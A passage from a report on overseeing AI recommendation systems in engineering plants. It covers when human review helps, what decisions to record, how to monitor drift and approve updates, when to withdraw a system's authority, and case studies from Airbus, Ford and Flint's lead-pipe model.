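Practice probably works best with immediate feedback. In *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, nine inspectors in advanced training used a tool that showed their hits, misses and false calls after each image. Their detection improved quickly, though the researchers say a follow-up is needed because the group was so small.

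### When the system is better than the reviewer

If a system is right more often than its reviewer, as the DiagnosticIQ scores suggest may already be true for some diagnoses, the review can make the results worse. Let *w* be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

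*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *f*

At Siemens, workers without heatmaps corrected 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions and wrongly overrode 6.5% of its correct ones. At these average rates, their review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 7.0% of the time. With heatmaps, the threshold falls to 1.4%. Giving reviewers better evidence can therefore keep human review worthwhile even when the AI is much more accurate than an unaided person.

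The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are in engineering. Needlessly rejecting a relief valve design wastes a few hours, while approving an undersized valve could lead to a burst vessel. Reviewers in the maintenance office catch six errors a day. If each missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless rejection, catching those six offsets up to 120 needless rejections.

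The radiologists are a real example of this difference. The AI alone had a higher balanced accuracy (82.2%) than radiologists who saw only its score (79.1%). But the radiologists detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI, and raised more false alarms. Whether their review was an improvement depends on whether missed lesions or false alarms matter more.

For some work, the firm can also have the engineer produce the design and the AI system check it for mistakes. In the tests of mechanical simulations, the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the simpler tasks. This arrangement saves less time, but the engineer keeps practising design and knows the work well enough to judge whether the mistakes the system reports are real.

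## Keeping records, monitoring the system and withdrawing its authority

Errors that both the AI system and its reviewer miss may stay hidden for years. After the I-35W bridge collapsed, investigators had to work without the calculations for its main gusset plates. AI can make an investigation even harder, because the supplier may have replaced the model by then, and even the same model may give a different answer when run again. Somebody therefore has to save the evidence when the decision is made.

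### What to record

The table shows a complete record for an invented case, in which an AI system recommended replacing a pump bearing.

| What to record | Entry | Why somebody may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and date | Cooling pump A, drive-end bearing, 9 February 2026 | To find the record from the machine |
| Inputs | Vibration up from 4.1 to 6.8 mm/s in three weeks; sensor V-12, calibrated June 2025; copy of readings attached | The database may have changed since |
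| Versions | Model 3.2, instructions 14, alarm rules of 5 January | To find other decisions with the same fault |
| Assumptions | Pump keeps its present speed | To see when the conclusion stops holding |
| Output and alternatives shown | Replace now (30% chance of failure before the April shutdown), or measure again in two weeks | To see what the reviewer could choose from |
| Reviewer and reasons | M. Keller, 14 minutes. Handheld meter read 6.6 mm/s; pump B can take over until 2 March | To tell a considered decision from a quick click |
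| Final action | Technician replaced the bearing on 2 March | It may differ from the recommendation |
| Outcome | Light wear on the old bearing; vibration fell to 2.3 mm/s | To judge the decision |

Reviewers should write down their reasons before they know the outcome, because later explanations tend to fit whatever happened. The final action needs its own entry because the plant often follows a recommendation only in part or with changes.

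PEGNL requires auditable records of the AI tool, its version and source, its role in the work, the validation steps and the references. Its list leaves out the alternatives considered and the outcome of the decision, which a plant needs in order to learn from its decisions. Automatic logs, such as the AI Engineer's log of its own design changes, can supply several entries but not the reviewer's reasons.

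The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for equipment that lasts decades. It is safer to keep each record for as long as the equipment is in service, in a format that people can open without the supplier's software.

### What aviation guidance asks for

In Issue 02, EASA distinguishes three purposes for recording data from an AI system.

| Purpose | Who uses the data | Example |
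|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that operates the system | An airline studies how its crews use the system |
| Continuous safety assessment | The company that applied for approval | The company checks whether inputs have drifted from those it designed for |
| Accident investigation | Official investigators | Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events |

For the first two purposes, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, as well as longer-term trends. Recording should start automatically, when the system starts or earlier, and continue for as long as the system operates.

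Accident investigators need the exact order of inputs and outputs. They also need to see where communication between the person and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the person's workstation. On an aircraft, the recorder's memory must survive a crash and hold its data for long periods without power. A process plant can get similar protection by keeping a copy of its records off site.

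Official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible. PEGNL, by contrast, wants records that are good enough for disciplinary proceedings. Reviewers who expect a disciplinary panel to read the record may leave out their doubts, so a plant should at least keep routine monitoring separate from decisions about pay and promotion.

EASA also asks applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, but lets them choose the values. It says that fields other than airworthiness still need specific guidance. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging under the AI Act, for events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system and those that help its users monitor it.

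### What to monitor

No single measure shows whether oversight is working, and each of these can mislead.

| Measure | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The system now sees conditions that nobody tested | Inputs can look normal while their link to faults changes |
| Errors found later | Wrong recommendations are getting through | Recent decisions look better because their errors have had less time to appear |
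| Missed faults | Unflagged machines are failing | Finding none may mean that nobody checked enough machines |
| Overrides | The system or the reviewers have changed | The rate does not show which |
| Review time | Reviewers are reading less | Easier cases also take less time |

EASA wants systems to monitor both the range and distribution of their inputs. Suppose a model was tested on pump vibration readings from 0 to 10 mm/s, with an average of 3 mm/s. After technicians mount the sensors differently, the average rises to 5 mm/s. Every reading is still within the range, but the model may now mistake many healthy pumps for worn ones.

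Some errors are found only later, so the plant should compare decisions of the same age. If 2% of last year's approvals proved wrong within six months, the plant should compare that figure with this year's approvals after six months, not two. Random checks of unflagged machines and tests with planted errors provide some of the information still missing.

### Failures that never happened

Suppose an AI system recommends replacing 100 bearings, the plant replaces them all, and no pump fails. The result would be the same whether all 100 bearings or none had been about to fail. Replacing a part early removes the evidence that would have shown whether the recommendation was right.

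Examining the old parts helps engineers judge the recommendation, since a deep crack supports it and a spotless bearing counts against it. But they cannot tell from light wear, as in the example record, how many more weeks the bearing would have lasted. A workshop can run some old parts to failure on a test bench, although conditions there may be gentler than in the plant.

Where a failure is cheap and harmless, the plant can test the system's forecasts by leaving some parts in place. In an illustrative trial, a system forecasts that each of 40 office ventilation fans has a 60% chance of failing within six months. The plant replaces 20, chosen at random, and only five of the other 20 fail in that time. If the forecast were right and the fans failed independently, five or fewer failures would happen less than once in 500 such trials, so the system is probably recommending replacement too early.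 Nobody should run this kind of trial on a part whose failure could injure someone.

Prevented failures can also spoil the data for the next version of the model. If technicians always replace bearings that vibrate strongly, the records will contain many strong vibrations with no failure afterwards. A model trained on these records without the replacement dates could learn that strong vibration is safe.

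### Twelve rejections out of 40

In another illustrative plant, reviewers normally reject 10% of recommendations. After a model update they reject 12 of the next 40, when the plant would expect about four. If each recommendation still had a 10% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the chance of at least 12 rejections would be:

P(12 or more) = sum from *k* = 12 to 40 of C(40, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(40 − *k*) ≈ 0.0004

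C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* recommendations out of 40. The resulting probability is about 1 in 2,600, so chance is a poor explanation.

It matters a lot whether the reviewers' decisions were independent. Suppose the 40 recommendations concerned only ten machines, four for each, and reviewers accepted or rejected each machine's four together. They would have rejected the recommendations for three of the ten machines, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. Someone should check for such groups before attributing the rejections to the update.

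Even a real change may have causes other than a worse model. Reviewers who know about an update may look harder for mistakes, or a recent training course may have made them more careful. The new batch may also contain harder cases. To separate these explanations, the plant can run both versions on the same 40 cases and hide from reviewers which version produced each answer. No reviewer should see both answers to the same case.

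| Rejected from old version | Rejected from new version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 | The new version is worse |
| 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 | The reviewers are stricter, or the cases are harder |

An independent engineer should also check whether the 12 rejections were right. If the reviewers have become stricter and their new rejections are correct, they were probably approving too much before, and the plant should recheck a sample of the earlier approvals.

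A plant that sets an alarm at ten rejections in 40 would get a false alarm in about one batch in 200. But if the true rejection rate doubled from 10% to 20%, a single batch would set off the alarm only 27% of the time. The plant should therefore also add up the results over several batches.

### Approving an update

EASA warned in September 2026 that AI systems can be sensitive to model updates. A change to the instructions, the alarm thresholds or the connected data can matter as much as a new model, so each should go through the same procedure:

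1. **Test on past cases.** Run both versions on cases with known answers that neither version has learned from. Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 right and the new one 186. The new version may have corrected 14 errors and introduced eight. If several of those eight concern fire pumps, the better total is no reason to release it.
2. **Run it beside the old version.** The new version receives live data, but nobody acts on its output. Engineers investigate the disagreements, plus a random sample of the agreements, because both versions can be wrong.
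3. **Release it in stages.** Start with equipment whose failure would do little harm, and keep the old version ready to restore.
4. **Approve it again.** A named person approves both the version and its authority level. It may be sensible to start at a lower level until reviewers know what mistakes the new version makes.

A supplier that hosts the model may replace it without asking the plant, so the contract should let the plant keep the old version long enough to complete these steps.

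A recent case involving conventional aircraft software shows the value of being able to reverse an update. According to EASA, a software update introduced a weakness into an onboard computer of the Airbus A320 family, which became apparent on a JetBlue flight on October 30, 2025. Intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). EASA issued an emergency directive on November 28. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the directive covered around 6,000 aircraft and gave airlines until November 30 to comply. On newer aircraft, airlines essentially had to reverse the update, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware.

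Tests on past cases can easily miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Releasing an update in stages limits how much equipment has the fault when it appears.

### Withdrawing authority

People find it hard to agree that a system has become unsafe while they depend on it, so the plant should fix the triggers before it starts using the system. These are illustrative:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
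|---|---|
| The system misses a fault that could have injured someone | Stop using it for that type of equipment |
| Reviewers reject at least ten of 40 recommendations | Require approval of every action while someone investigates |
| Inputs leave the tested range | Diagnose the affected machines by hand |
| The supplier reports a serious error | Stop the system and search past decisions |

A named person on every shift must be able to stop the system without asking a manager or the supplier. Restarting it should require more approval than stopping it, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than continuing with a dangerous fault.

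The plant also needs a manual method that its staff can carry out. If diagnosing a pump by hand takes 25 minutes and reviewing one of the system's recommendations takes six, a reviewer with 400 minutes a day can diagnose 16 pumps or review 66 recommendations. The plant therefore needs a list of which machines to diagnose first and which can wait. Staff should practise the whole method, for example by working one day each quarter without the system. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the risk of de-skilling among the matters an assessment should cover.

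The carmaker Ford's experience is a warning about losing expertise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of the company's most experienced engineers left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired 350 veterans over three years. According to Motor1, a Ford vice president told reporters that the company had wrongly expected AI and its own existing design requirements to produce a high-quality product.

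This is the company's own account, and it does not show that AI caused any defects. The title of OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) suggests that AI did, but according to the page's note on one of the news reports, there is no indication that the AI systems caused harm.

After stopping a faulty system, the plant has to find the past decisions that the fault affected. Suppose model 3.2 interpreted readings from one type of vibration sensor as lower than they were. The records show 1,800 recommendations from that version, of which 140 used readings from that type of sensor. In 22 of those, the system recommended leaving the machine alone. Technicians should inspect those machines first, along with any others with that type of sensor for which the system raised no alarm. A search of recommendations will miss the second group, so the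 plant also needs a list of everything the system monitored.

### When Flint stopped using its model

No published accident investigation seems to cover an engineering failure that resulted from people approving a faulty AI recommendation. The best-documented case of withdrawing a system's authority is from Flint, Michigan, where the city stopped using a model that worked.

After Flint's drinking water became contaminated with lead, the city had to replace the lead pipes connecting homes to the water mains, but its records of their locations were wrong almost as often as they were right. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes a model that used property records, old maps and water tests to predict which homes had dangerous pipes. Digging up a pipe showed what it was made of, so the city could check every prediction it acted on.

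In 2018 the city hired a new engineering firm, AECOM, which set the model's recommendations aside. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* cites a count of 10,531 properties explored by mid-December, of which 1,567 had lead pipes. The hit rate was 15%, compared with more than 80% earlier, according to Michigan Public (2019). Crews dug at 417 properties in one voting precinct and found no dangerous pipes, but did not dig in a precinct where the model predicted that 93% of digs would find them. After a lawsuit, the city resumed using the model in 2019, and the hit rate returned almost to its former level.

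Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. With a hit rate of *r*, the average cost of each replacement is:

$5,000 + $3,000 × (1/*r* − 1)

At 80% this is $5,750, and at 15% it is $22,000. Webb and colleagues built the model, so they had an interest in the comparison, but the digging results are public. The formula overstates the money wasted, because the city later decided to check every property and crews would have had to do many of the fruitless digs eventually. By July 2026 the city had checked almost 32,000 properties and replaced roughly 11,600 pipes, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026). Families with lead pipes also waited longer, which was the more lasting harm.

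The hit rate was below 20% in every month of 2018, so a monthly comparison with the earlier results would have revealed the problem almost at once. An organisation that withdraws a system should therefore keep measuring the manual replacement against the same standard.

Some residents were also upset that crews dug up their neighbours' pipes and not their own, and few had reason to trust a model they could not check. Accounts differ on what the new firm received. Webb and colleagues say it had the model's predictions, while WIRED reports that the firm's representative told the city council that his team was offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. A dated record of the handover would have settled the question.
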